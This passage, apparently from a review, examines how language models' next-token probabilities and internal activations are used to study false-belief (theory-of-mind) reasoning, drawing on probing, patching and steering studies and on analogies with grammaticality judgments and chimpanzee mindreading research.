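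Some evidence that long reasoning lowers accuracy may be a result of the test set-up. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) report that o3's accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 69.3% at its highest, and that DeepSeek R1's errors cluster in replies of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. But they limited replies to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, so many of R1's errors may be replies that the limit cut off. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, as one would expect if it had often reached the limit before answering.

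Getachew and Saparov had the same problem with R1. Its most common failure on their longer stories was running out of context before reaching an answer. An unfinished text doesn't give the box or the basket as its answer, so studies should count such texts separately from those that end with the wrong location.

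## What computation inside the model produces these probabilities?

Anyone can read a model's written reasoning, but a computation inside the network produces each token of it, just as one produces a "box" that directly follows Sean's story. Two very different computations could give "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.10. One might store where Sean last saw the book, in the box, and retrieve that when the text mentions what he thinks. The other might only register that something changed while somebody was out of the room, and then favour whichever container came first. Researchers have to examine or alter the network's internal activity to tell the two apart.

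A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates that list in a series of layers. Within each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final token into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities. This last step preserves differences:

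log p(box) − log p(basket) = logit(box) − logit(basket)

A change in the logit difference is therefore the same thing as a change in the natural log-odds that the behavioural tests use.

### Probing, patching and steering

Probing means training a simple classifier, the probe, to predict some property of a text from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the information is present in the network, but the model may not use it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." From the activations at a colour word, a probe identified perfectly whether the word belonged to the belief or to reality. But the part of those activations that controlled the model's answers did not encode this difference, and altering it changed answers about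 reality almost as readily as answers about Anna's belief.

Patching means running the model on two texts, copying some activations from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes. If it does, those activations affect the answer. Patching can only reveal the effects of differences between the two texts, so the choice of texts determines which effects it can detect.

Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the model's activations. Researchers often use the average difference between the activations for two kinds of text as the direction. A successful result shows that adding the direction can change the answer, but adding almost any direction can do that if it is large enough. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), reports that a direction built from averages changed 48% of answers. Random directions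 of the same size changed between 16% and 58%, so the result is not evidence that the averaged direction had a special effect.

### Finding a character's belief in the activations

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used probes on BigToM stories. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." For each attention head in Mistral-7B, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it.

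Many heads carried enough information for the first task. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy. Noor believes the almond-milk statement only if she saw the swap, and the oat-milk statement only if she didn't. The probes just add up weighted activations, so they could not work out her belief from separately stored facts about the milk and what she saw. The model must already have combined those facts, at least in part.

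Zhu and colleagues then steered the heads towards the activity typical of statements that the character believes and that are false. The table gives the percentage of belief questions answered correctly, with the last column counting only scenarios in which both versions were right:

| Model | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
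| Mistral-7B, steered | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering made Mistral genuinely better, but DeepSeek gained 27 points on false beliefs while getting hardly any more scenarios fully right, so steering seems mostly to have pushed DeepSeek towards the answer that contradicts reality. Steering along the same direction also improved Mistral's predictions of what characters would do, from 26% to 33% on the strict measure, although Zhu and colleagues had derived the direction from questions about beliefs. Steering also changed the next-token probabilities, and stronger steering eventually reversed which option was more likely.

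A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can find patterns in noise, so Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, retrained their probes on shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to chance. With the correct labels, the probes kept most of their accuracy even when given only a small summary of the activations. Across 12 Pythia and Llama 2 models, information about reality appeared in the first layers and information about the character's belief in the middle ones. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, small changes to the prompt that didn't affect the story's meaning, such as adding ten random tokens, could make the probes less accurate about beliefs, while information about reality was fairly stable. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found belief information with similar probes in LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that also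 processes video.

### Looking up who did what

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) patched Llama 3 70B to trace how it gets from a story to an answer, which probes don't show. In their stories, Bob might fill a jar with beer and Carla then fill a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds.

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model marks each character, object and drink as first or second in the story. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for "second character" and "second object". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies the same two marks to the end of the prompt. Attention heads match them with the marks stored at "coffee" and retrieve the drink's own mark, "second drink". Another match then retrieves the word "coffee" itself. They call each match a lookback.

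The best evidence that the model marks a drink's place in the story before it retrieves the word comes from copying activations between two stories. In the original story, the first drink is Bob's beer and the right answer is "coffee". Suppose a second story puts Carla first and has her fill the cup with tea. The researchers copied the activations at the end of the second prompt into the run on the original story. When they did this after layer 56, the model output "tea", so by then the activations held the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model output "beer", which is wrong in both stories but is the first drink in the original. The copied activations therefore held a mark for the first drink rather than the word "tea".

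Some stories also say whether one character can observe the other. This information stays at the sentence that mentions it until about layer 23, and its effect appears at the question from about layer 31. Between those layers, patching either place alone did not change the answer, but patching both together did, as expected if the model has to match a mark at one place with a mark at the other. Prakash and colleagues couldn't determine exactly what the model retrieves through this match.

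They found similar results in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 405B. But each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the account explains only successes. The characters in these stories also never hold outdated beliefs. Each character either knows what is in a container or doesn't, and the prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" if they don't. To retrieve what Carla put in the cup, the model must keep track of who did what, as it would in any story. The researchers report that the mechanism also appears on BigToM, where characters do hold false beliefs.

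### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues tested directly whether a model uses the same components for beliefs as for other outdated information. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct matched prompts of three kinds:

- Belief: Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
- Photograph: someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show it?
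- Python: the line "b = a.copy()" makes a separate copy of a list, and the program then changes an item in the original. What is that item in b?

In all three prompts, the right answer is the old value. Each prompt has a counterpart whose right answer is the new value, because Alice watches the move, the photographer arrives after it, or the program has "b = a", which makes b another name for the same list.

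The researchers call a mismatch between the representation and the current facts divergence. They patched one attention head at a time at the last token of the prompt, using pairs that differ in divergence, in the right answer, or in both:

| What differs | Copy activity from | Into | Answer the patch should favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Alice misses a move from Elm to Juniper (right answer: Elm) | Alice watches a move from Juniper to Elm (Elm) | Juniper |
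| Answer | Alice misses a move from Elm to Juniper (Elm) | Alice misses a move from Juniper to Elm (Juniper) | Elm |
| Both | Alice misses a move from Elm to Juniper (Elm) | Alice watches a move from Elm to Juniper (Juniper) | Elm |

In the first row, a head that carries only the answer will change nothing, because the answer is the same in both prompts. A head that carries the information that Alice's belief is outdated should push the model towards Juniper, which is wrong in both. Each head's score is the change that patching causes in a logit difference:

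score = [logit(favoured answer) − logit(original answer)] after patching − [the same difference] before patching

The heads that mattered for divergence were mainly in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48, and those that mattered for the answer were mainly in layers 36 to 46. Across all 1,920 heads, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.21. When divergence and the answer changed together, the sum of a head's two separate scores predicted its score for the combined change almost perfectly (r = 0.98). The divergence scores alone correlated with the combined scores at 0.81 and the answer scores alone at 0.72, both close to the 0.78 that exact addition would produce if the two sets of scores were equally spread out. Gemma-2-27B gave nearly the same result for the sum (r = 0.99). So detecting that a representation is outdated and retrieving the answer look like separate steps that use largely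 different components.

The same heads also tended to matter in all three domains. These are the correlations between their scores:

| Domains compared | Divergence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Belief and Python | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photograph and Python | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Two domains could use the same heads in different ways, so Sahin and colleagues also steered 22 of the divergence heads. For each domain, they set a head's steering direction to the average difference between its activity on outdated and up-to-date prompts. On belief prompts, the directions from photographs shifted the logit difference towards the other answer by 23.2, those from beliefs by 20.9 and those from Python by 15.6, all measured against random directions of the same length. Assigning the directions to the wrong heads moved the logit difference by less than 1.

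The researchers had fitted the belief direction on the same prompts they tested it on. That advantage makes the photograph direction's success more convincing. Transfer was weaker the other way, as the table shows in percentages of the effect of each domain's own direction:

| Prompts tested | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Python direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100 | 111 | 75 |
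| Photograph | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| Python | 36 | 39 | 100 |

### Large shifts in logits, small changes in answers

A shift of 20 logits multiplies the odds by several hundred million, but whether it changes the answer depends on how strongly the model preferred that answer to begin with. Sahin and colleagues' next experiment shows how far the two can come apart. They added or subtracted the average difference between false-belief and true-belief prompts at layer 41, just before a group of 26 retrieval heads:

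| | Subtracted, false-belief prompts | Added, true-belief prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in logit difference | 13.5 | 5.4 |
| Accuracy before steering | 96.9% | 92.9% |
| Accuracy after steering | 94.2% | 64.4% |
| Accuracy with a random direction | 94.7% | 85.8% |

The larger shift changed far fewer answers, hardly more than a random direction did.

The experiment tested whether the divergence signal directs the retrieval heads. Steering the signal shifted their attention from the old location to the current one, or the reverse. Restoring the part of the heads' activity that controls where they attend undid 21% of the shift in logits on false-belief prompts and 58% on true-belief prompts, compared with 5% and 7% for other heads. The signal therefore works partly through these heads, but much of its effect must happen some other way.

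The evidence from these studies depends on probability scoring. Sahin and colleagues select attention heads by their effect on the logits of two candidate answers. Prakash and colleagues, and Steele and colleagues, count changed answers, but they find the relevant parts of the model's activity by searching for whatever most raises the score of the answer they predict. The choice of candidate answers can therefore affect which components seem to matter, as it affects a model's accuracy.

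### What the shared signal tracks

Sahin and colleagues' stories always mention the outdated location first, so heads that seem to track outdated beliefs might only track whether the answer comes first or second. The 192 passages about Sean and others avoid this problem by varying the order. The Python prompts also help test it, because the researchers could keep the answer in the same position while varying whether b was a copy. Patching the heads they had selected on belief stories still shifted the answer, by 0.4 logits in one direction and 1.3 in the other. So position can't be the whole explanation, though nobody has run the same control on the stories.

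Another Python test suggests that the signal may be less specific than a belief about a particular object. In the test, a program copies a list and then changes only the first item of the original, so the copy as a whole is outdated but its second item is still correct. The divergence heads' activity reflected whether the whole list was outdated, and little about the queried item beyond that. If the same holds for people, their activity would reflect whether Sean missed something, not whether he is wrong about the book. Inferring a false belief from a missed event fails when someone takes the book out and puts it back in the same place. The evidence is only suggestive, because the heads' activity followed the item's position in the text even more closely.

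Steele and colleagues also find a general mechanism, using a different method. They trained a search to find the smallest part of the model's activity that changes an answer when copied from one text to another. One part holds the colour, whether believed or real. Another, at the end of the question, selects between belief and reality. When they copied this second part from a text about a different object in a different colour, the model always switched to the believed colour of the original object. A search like this can find activity that changes answers but plays no part in normal processing, so they also removed the second part from OLMo 2 7B. The model's accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to 0%.

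Their companion paper reports that a selector trained on hypothetical statements ("If things were different, the cup would be green") also largely controls answers about paintings, the past and beliefs, and that belief did not stand out from the other cases. That comparison used models of about 3 billion parameters and texts that state the belief outright. In the first paper, models of this size could not reliably work out a belief from what a character had seen, so the comparison gives little evidence about that harder step.

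### The "think" vector

Steering can also show how the word "thinks" makes models favour the Start location. Kouwenhoven and colleagues took passages that were identical except for the ending, which was either "thinks the book is in the" or "goes to get the book from the". They recorded the activations of OLMo 2 7B Instruct at the last token and subtracted the "goes to get" activations from the "thinks" activations to get the "think" vector. To keep a story's details out of the vector, they tested each of the 12 scenarios with a vector built from the other 11.

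They tried layers 8 to 16 and found the strongest effects at layers 10 to 12. These are the changes in accuracy there:

| Passage | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | higher | lower |
| False belief, "thinks" | lower | lower |
| True belief, "goes to get" | lower | higher |
| True belief, "thinks" | little change | higher |

If the vector pushes the model towards the Start location, adding it should raise accuracy on false beliefs and lower it on true ones, and subtracting it should do the reverse. Six of the eight results fit. The clear exception is that adding the vector lowered accuracy on false beliefs with "thinks". Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that adding "thinks" a second time only disrupts the model there, since accuracy was already near its maximum.

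The paper describes the vector as a direction between knowledge states, but the two passages in each pair have the same knowledge state. They differ in wording, including "in" and "from" as well as the verbs. Testing on a new scenario doesn't remove this problem, because the two endings follow the same pattern in every scenario. The result therefore supports the view that the ending biases the answer through an identifiable direction in the activations, but it doesn't isolate the meaning of "thinks". The experiment compared the steered model with the unsteered one. A comparison with random directions would strengthen the result, although random disruption would be unlikely to produce opposite effects when added and subtracted. The paper also suggests asking factual questions during steering. If the vector made the model misreport where the book really is, its effect would not be specific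 to beliefs.

### A representation of belief or of outdated information?

The evidence supports both a general mechanism and one specific to people, probably at different stages. Before a model can treat Alice's belief as outdated, it has to work out from the story that she could not see the truck move. For a photograph, it has to work out when someone took it, and a Python list requires a different inference again. Sahin and colleagues patched only the last token of the prompt, by which point the model may have already made these inferences. The signal they found there could therefore be general even if the steps leading up to it apply only to people. Prakash and colleagues found an earlier step that depends on who can observe whom, but no one has tested whether models also use it for photographs or program code.

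These models therefore represent beliefs in a modest sense. Their activations contain information about what a character takes to be true, separately from what is true, and changing those activations changes the answers. No study has found a component that serves only beliefs, though Sahin and colleagues note that such components may still exist. People may differ from the models, since the right temporoparietal junction, a brain area near the right temple and ear, responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Whether a model needs anything comparable to count as having a theory of mind is a separate question.

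In the study by Rivière and colleagues, Sean's absence affected OLMo 2 13B's predictions about Anna. A signal inside the model that marks outdated information without identifying who holds it would explain this. A story with three containers could test the explanation. Sean leaves after seeing the book in the box, Anna leaves after seeing it in the basket, and a third person then moves it to a drawer. Sean and Anna now have different false beliefs, so the model can answer correctly about both only if it has linked each outdated location to the right person.

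## When do likelihoods support a claim of understanding?

Suppose a model gives "box" a probability of 0.66 after "Sean thinks the book is in the". That number is not the model's estimate of how likely Sean is to believe that the book is in the box. The model predicts what a writer would put next, and Sean's belief is only one of the things that decide this. The prediction also depends on the words writers use for a belief and on how stories usually go. It can be written as a sum over the beliefs that Sean might have:

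p("box" | story) = Σ p(belief | story) × p("box" | belief, story)

The first factor is the belief estimate, which is how likely each belief is, given the story. The second is how likely a writer is to use the word "box" if Sean has that belief. This second factor can be less than 1 even if Sean believes the object is in the box, because the writer might write "carton" instead or mention the room.

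Expectations about stories can affect both factors. Writers seldom have someone move a book unless it matters later, so a model may expect Sean to be mistaken regardless of what he saw. Hu, Sosa and Ullman discuss a test item about a hard drive that contains audio files but is labeled "video files". An engineer finds the drive, and her boss tells her to ignore the label. She should believe her boss, but the item introduces the label with the words "Yet, confusingly", which suggest from the start that somebody will be misled.

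### Many belief estimates fit one probability

Two invented models illustrate the problem. To keep the arithmetic simple, "box" and "basket" are the only possible words, and the writer is equally reliable whichever place Sean has in mind.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate that Sean believes the book is in the box | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| How often the word matches the belief | 70% | 100% |
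| "Box" because Sean believes it is there | 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 | 0.66 × 1 = 0.66 |
| "Box" although Sean believes it is in the basket | 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 | 0.34 × 0 = 0 |
| Probability of "box" | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Model A assigns a fairly high probability to one belief Sean might hold and assumes loose wording, while Model B assigns that belief a much lower probability and assumes exact wording. Their log-odds are identical, so we cannot infer a model's belief estimate from one probability.

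If a model has no preference for either word and its word matches Sean's belief more often than not, a probability of 0.66 for "box" requires an estimate of at least 0.66 that Sean believes the object is in the box. This minimum no longer holds if the model also prefers one word. Suppose it would write "box" 90% of the time when Sean believes the object is in the box and 50% of the time when he believes it is in the basket. An estimate of only 0.40 that he believes it is in the box then gives "box" a probability of 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.66, even though the model's estimate favours the basket.

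Researchers can narrow things down by measuring the second factor separately. They add a sentence that settles what Sean believes, once for each location, and look up the probability of "box" each time. Then:

belief estimate = [p(box | story) − p(box | basket belief stated)] / [p(box | box belief stated) − p(box | basket belief stated)]

This gives (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.90 for Model A and 0.66 for Model B. The method assumes that stating the belief changes nothing else. But a sentence that names the box also makes it easy for the model to repeat "box", so "Sean is sure that nobody has touched the book" would be better than "Sean believes the book is in the box".

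Comparing the false-belief and true-belief versions of a story also helps. If the wording factor is the same in both, the change in the probability of "box" equals the change in the belief estimate multiplied by the bottom line of the formula. A change in the probability therefore shows that the belief estimate changed, but not by how much.

Anna, who always knows where the book is, provides another comparison. Rivière and colleagues found that OLMo 2 13B's log-odds for her shifted both with what Sean had seen and with the word "thinks". If Sean's log-odds shifted by 2.5 between versions and Anna's by 1.5 (invented numbers), only about 1.0 would be specific to Sean. The rest could come from a general expectation that somebody in the story is wrong.

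All these methods assume that the model has a belief estimate. The sum describes how a writer who keeps track of Sean's belief would choose words, but a language model only has to produce the total. A program that only checks for the word "watches" also produces a total, so the formula would return a "belief estimate" for it too.

### The same dispute about grammar

Linguists have argued for longer about whether probability can measure grammaticality. Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was very unlikely when he wrote it, but English speakers recognise it as grammatical. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, analyse the problem with a similar sum. They add over the messages m that a writer might want to convey, and over whether the writer follows the grammar (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0):

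p(sentence) = Σ p(sentence | m, g) × p(g | m) × p(m)

A language model can give an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than a grammatical one if the ungrammatical sentence conveys a more likely message. For example, GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

The solution is to compare two sentences that convey the same message and differ by one error. If p(m) is the probability of the message and ε is the small probability of an error, the correct sentence has a log probability of roughly log p(m), and the incorrect one has roughly log p(m) + log ε plus a constant. The constant depends on how many other errors the writer could have made and on how likely the neighbouring messages are. Subtracting one log probability from the other removes log p(m), so the difference depends mainly on the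 error.

This also answers an objection by Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther, who point out that people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another. If probability reflected grammaticality, they argue, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Given the sum, we should not expect such a threshold, because some messages are much more likely than others.

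The experiments mostly support the analysis. Across 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese, the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were positively correlated, as they should be if both depend on the same message. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. When Hu, Wilcox and colleagues pooled the English sentences instead of pairing them, the separation score was never above 0.75. This score is the proportion of correct choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence picked at random, with chance at 0.5, so the two results are closer than the argument suggests. But the best pooled scores came from rules that correct for length, and plain log probability did worse.

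Accuracy on Sean's stories counts any log-odds above 0 as a choice of the box, and this kind of threshold fails for grammar. Sensitivity is closer to a matched pair because it compares the same two words in two versions of the story. But the match is looser than in grammar, because changing what Sean saw also changes other words and the order of events, any of which could affect the prediction.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, looked for grammaticality inside 25 models instead. Their probe was a single direction, the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They fitted it on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that had only learned to detect probable sentences should have failed on new material, but accuracy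 fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. The probes sometimes also distinguished sentences by other properties, such as plausibility.

The same design could be used to study beliefs. Researchers could fit a probe only on passages where the model gives the wrong location the higher probability, then test whether the probe detects the character's belief in other passages. A success would show that the model has information about the belief that its next-word probabilities don't reveal.

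### Whose uncertainty is it?

Even if a belief estimate of 0.66 is correct, it reflects the model's uncertainty rather than Sean's. Sean put his book in the box himself and is probably certain it is there, but the model may not have inferred whether he could see the book being moved.

If Sean heard a basket creak while he was in the kitchen, he may not know whether the book is in the box or the basket, and a good reader can be certain that he is unsure. A model that understands this might give "box" and "basket" equal probabilities, but a model that has lost track of the story might do the same. To tell these cases apart, a researcher could end the passage with "When it comes to where the book is, Sean feels" and compare the probabilities of "certain" and "unsure".

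Sicilia and Alikhani (2025), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, define a measure for how far a person's confidence departs from the facts, which they call false uncertainty:

false uncertainty = P − p

P is how likely the person thinks something is, and p is how likely it really is. Suppose Anna moves things roughly half the time she is left alone, and Sean doesn't know this. He might be 0.9 confident that the book is still in the box when the real chance is 0.5, so his false uncertainty, the difference between the two, is 0.4. How sure a model is that Sean's confidence is 0.9 is a separate number.

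Sicilia and Alikhani tested eight models on real conversations, including negotiations over camping supplies and video chats between strangers. The models had to estimate how certain a participant was of, for example, liking the other person. Their estimates explained at most 7% of the variation in people's uncertainty. In one chat, Llama 3.1 70B estimated 90% when the reference value was 27%. The reference values are uncertain, because the researchers had to convert ratings such as "how much do you like this person" into probabilities, and people find the task hard too. In the basic method, the models wrote a number, so the result is about their stated estimates, not their next-token probabilities.

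### Three ways to interpret a pass

In their original study, Trott and colleagues describe three positions on what GPT-3's success means, and endorse none of them.

On the first view, called the duck test, behaviour is enough to show understanding. If something looks, swims and quacks like a duck, it probably is one. The best argument for this view is that psychologists have used false-belief tasks to argue that infants and apes can represent beliefs, so it seems arbitrary to dismiss the same evidence from a program. The ability could also come in degrees, in which case GPT-3's 74.5% would indicate a weaker form of what people have.

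But an equal score is weaker evidence of the ability when the test-taker could have learned the pattern of right answers from examples. Unlike an ape, a language model could have learned it from the many stories in its training data about people who look for things in the wrong place.

The opposite position, axiomatic rejection, starts from the premise that a language model cannot attribute beliefs because it has no body, no goals and no social life. On this view, a model's success is evidence that the false-belief task is a poor test of that ability, since something without the ability has passed. Trott and colleagues mention Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around it. The strongest argument for this position is that a model has connected "believes" only with other words, whereas a child also connects it with people.

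The weakness of axiomatic rejection is that no behaviour, however varied, could count against it. Its defenders must also explain why working out where Sean will look requires a body. People may need a social life to learn this, but it doesn't follow that a social life is part of the ability.

A model's success on a test does not have to discredit the test for people. Hu, Sosa and Ullman describe a robot that passes the mirror test. The test can still be valid for children even if the robot does not recognise itself, though the robot's engineer might conclude otherwise.

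A test can measure an ability in people without measuring it in models. Trott and colleagues call this position differential construct validity and attribute it to Ullman. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) gives the best argument for it. A large body of research links children's scores on such tests to landmarks in their social development, and no comparable landmarks exist for language models.

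This argument's claims about humans are weaker than they sound. According to reviews that Trott and colleagues cite, some theory-of-mind tests correlate poorly with one another and don't reliably predict people's social behaviour. Anyone who makes this argument also has to specify which differences in processing matter. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that a definition of mind based on behaviour may include things that don't have minds, while one based on details specific to humans may exclude beings that do.

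Differential construct validity seems the most reasonable of the three if it drops the assumption that models can't attribute beliefs, which Trott and colleagues say its holders may still make. Without that assumption, one can still argue that a test validated on children has to be validated again on models, and leave the result open.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists five kinds of evidence that psychologists use to validate a test: its content, the processes behind the answers, how its parts relate to each other, how scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of using it. Work on Sean's stories is strongest on content, because the passages are balanced, and much weaker on how scores relate to other measures. Nobody yet knows what a model with a log-odds shift of 3 does better in conversation than one with a shift of 1.

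### Matching answers or matching computations

Hu, Sosa and Ullman distinguish between answers and computations. People observe an action A and arrive at a mental state M by some computation f, while a model arrives at M′ by a computation f′. We can ask whether the model reaches the same answer as people (M′ = M), or whether it uses the same computation (f′ = f).

An even stronger claim is that the shared computation has the structure of a theory, which predicts actions from beliefs and desires and can also infer beliefs and desires from actions. Hu, Sosa and Ullman observe that most positive findings concern models' answers, while most negative findings come from altered stories designed to expose a different computation.

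One reason they give for testing a model's computation is that the model can improve its answers without changing its method. If a company adds every failed test item to the training data, it may in effect be extending a lookup table. They call this "training away" and recommend testing open models that nobody updates.

One obstacle is that psychologists don't agree on how people infer others' mental states. People might reason backwards from a theory of behaviour, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go straight from visible features to a mental state. If they sometimes do the last, a model that maps features directly onto beliefs might be using a method that people also use, although many would call it a shortcut.

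Log-odds describe M′ in more detail than answers do. If a model also matched the proportions of people choosing each location, that would rule out more alternatives, but more than one would remain. Evidence about f′ has to come from altering activations or from checking whether a model's predictions and inferences are consistent with each other. GPT-4o mostly failed those consistency checks.

### Mind reading or behaviour reading?

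Researchers who study animals have had a similar argument about chimpanzees. A chimpanzee that avoids food when a dominant rival can see it may be reasoning about what the rival sees. Or it may only know that rivals take food that lies in their line of gaze:

- Mind reading: situation → mental state → behaviour
- Behaviour reading: situation → behaviour

Daniel Povinelli and colleagues argue that the usual experiments can't distinguish the two. Any animal that knows the longer chain also knows that the situation leads to the behaviour, and that is all it needs to succeed. Philosophers call this the logical problem, and it applies directly to Sean. A model may work out that because he was in the kitchen, he believes the book is in the box and will look there. Or it may have learned from text that people who were out of the room go back to the first place.

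Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, replies that mind readers have to infer mental states from something they can observe, so a critic can always drop the inferred mental state from the explanation and describe what is left as behaviour reading, even when the mind reader is a person. Halina concludes that the logical problem is a general form of scepticism about anything unobservable, and that no single experiment could overcome it.

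Several experiments together can still provide evidence, through what John Stuart Mill called the method of agreement. Chimpanzees treat a rival as unable to see food when the rival faces away, has closed eyes or is behind an opaque barrier. These situations look different, and all they have in common is that the rival can't see the food. A critic can explain each result with a separate behaviour rule, but Halina points out that critics have proposed such rules only after the results were known, and that the rules have predicted nothing new.

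Heyes is less confident in the field than Halina, and in *Animal mindreading* describes it as a research programme that seems to be in trouble, partly because researchers find it hard to formulate alternatives to full mind reading. Halina's definition also requires only that an animal group situations by the mental state they share, whereas some theorists would require it to understand that a belief represents the world as well.

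Trott and colleagues consider Halina's approach promising for language models. It is harder to apply to them, however. A long list of separate rules is an implausible explanation for a chimpanzee, which has had few chances to learn each one. It is much more plausible for a model trained on hundreds of billions of words, which probably include descriptions of all the usual ways to miss something. The collection should therefore include situations that are unlikely to appear in the training text. It should also use the same cue in stories with opposite answers, as in these examples:

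| Sean doesn't find out about the move | Sean finds out |
|---|---|
| He is in the kitchen with the door closed | He is in the kitchen and watches through a glass door |
| He is asleep in his chair | He is pretending to be asleep and watches Anna |
| Anna moves the book in the dark | Anna moves the book in the dark and tells him |
| A lamp, which the story says freezes people's senses, is shining on him | The same lamp is in the room but switched off |

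A model that grouped these situations by what Sean knows would favour "box" throughout the left column and "basket" throughout the right. "Kitchen", "asleep" and "dark" appear in both columns, so a model can't get the answer from any one of those words and has to work out from the story how the lamp matters.

The existing probability evidence does not meet this standard. The 192 passages vary the objects, the wording and the order of mention, but in every false-belief version the character is absent during the move. Ullman's altered stories vary how characters come to know things, but GPT-3.5 mostly failed them, and the evidence that newer models do better comes from written answers rather than probabilities. Researchers could use probability scoring on a varied collection like the one in the table, at least for open models.

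### What each kind of result supports

If a model gives the right location the higher probability in nearly all the passages, with both endings, this supports the claim that its predictions depend on facts that determine what Sean believes. It also justifies expecting similar results on similar stories. To say that the model attributes beliefs, a researcher would also need to show that it succeeds across varied situations and that its log-odds for Anna stay the same whatever Sean saw. Even these results would not show that the model reasons as people do.

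A failure shows that a model is unreliable on that kind of story, but it is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, as the chimpanzee research illustrates. In an influential 1996 study by Povinelli and Timothy Eddy, chimpanzees mostly failed to distinguish a person who could see them from one who couldn't. But they had to choose which of two people to beg from, an unnatural task that took hundreds of training trials. When other researchers presented one person at a time, chimpanzees did better.

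The equivalent for a language model is to test it for the other knowledge that a story requires. If a model predicts that Sam will believe the label on a transparent bag of popcorn, the researcher can end the same story with "Looking at the bag, Sam can see the". If the model then gives "popcorn" a high probability, ignorance about transparent plastic no longer explains the mistake. The reason for a failure matters less to someone deciding whether to use the model. Hu, Sosa and Ullman accept that a strict test, including its extra difficulties, is appropriate where a mistake could harm people.

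A graded difference between two versions of a story shows that something in the changed text affected the prediction. It is tempting to go further and rank models by the size of the difference, but the ranking can be wrong. Here are two more invented models:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Belief estimate for the box, Sean away | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Belief estimate for the box, Sean watching | 0.25 | 0.05 |
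| How often the word matches the belief | 95% | 70% |
| Probability of "box", Sean away | 0.725 | 0.68 |
| Probability of "box", Sean watching | 0.275 | 0.32 |
| Difference | 0.45 | 0.36 |

Model D's predictions follow Sean's belief much better, but its probabilities differ less because they are spread over more possible wordings. Before comparing the two models, a researcher would have to state Sean's belief outright and measure how closely each model's next-word predictions follow it.
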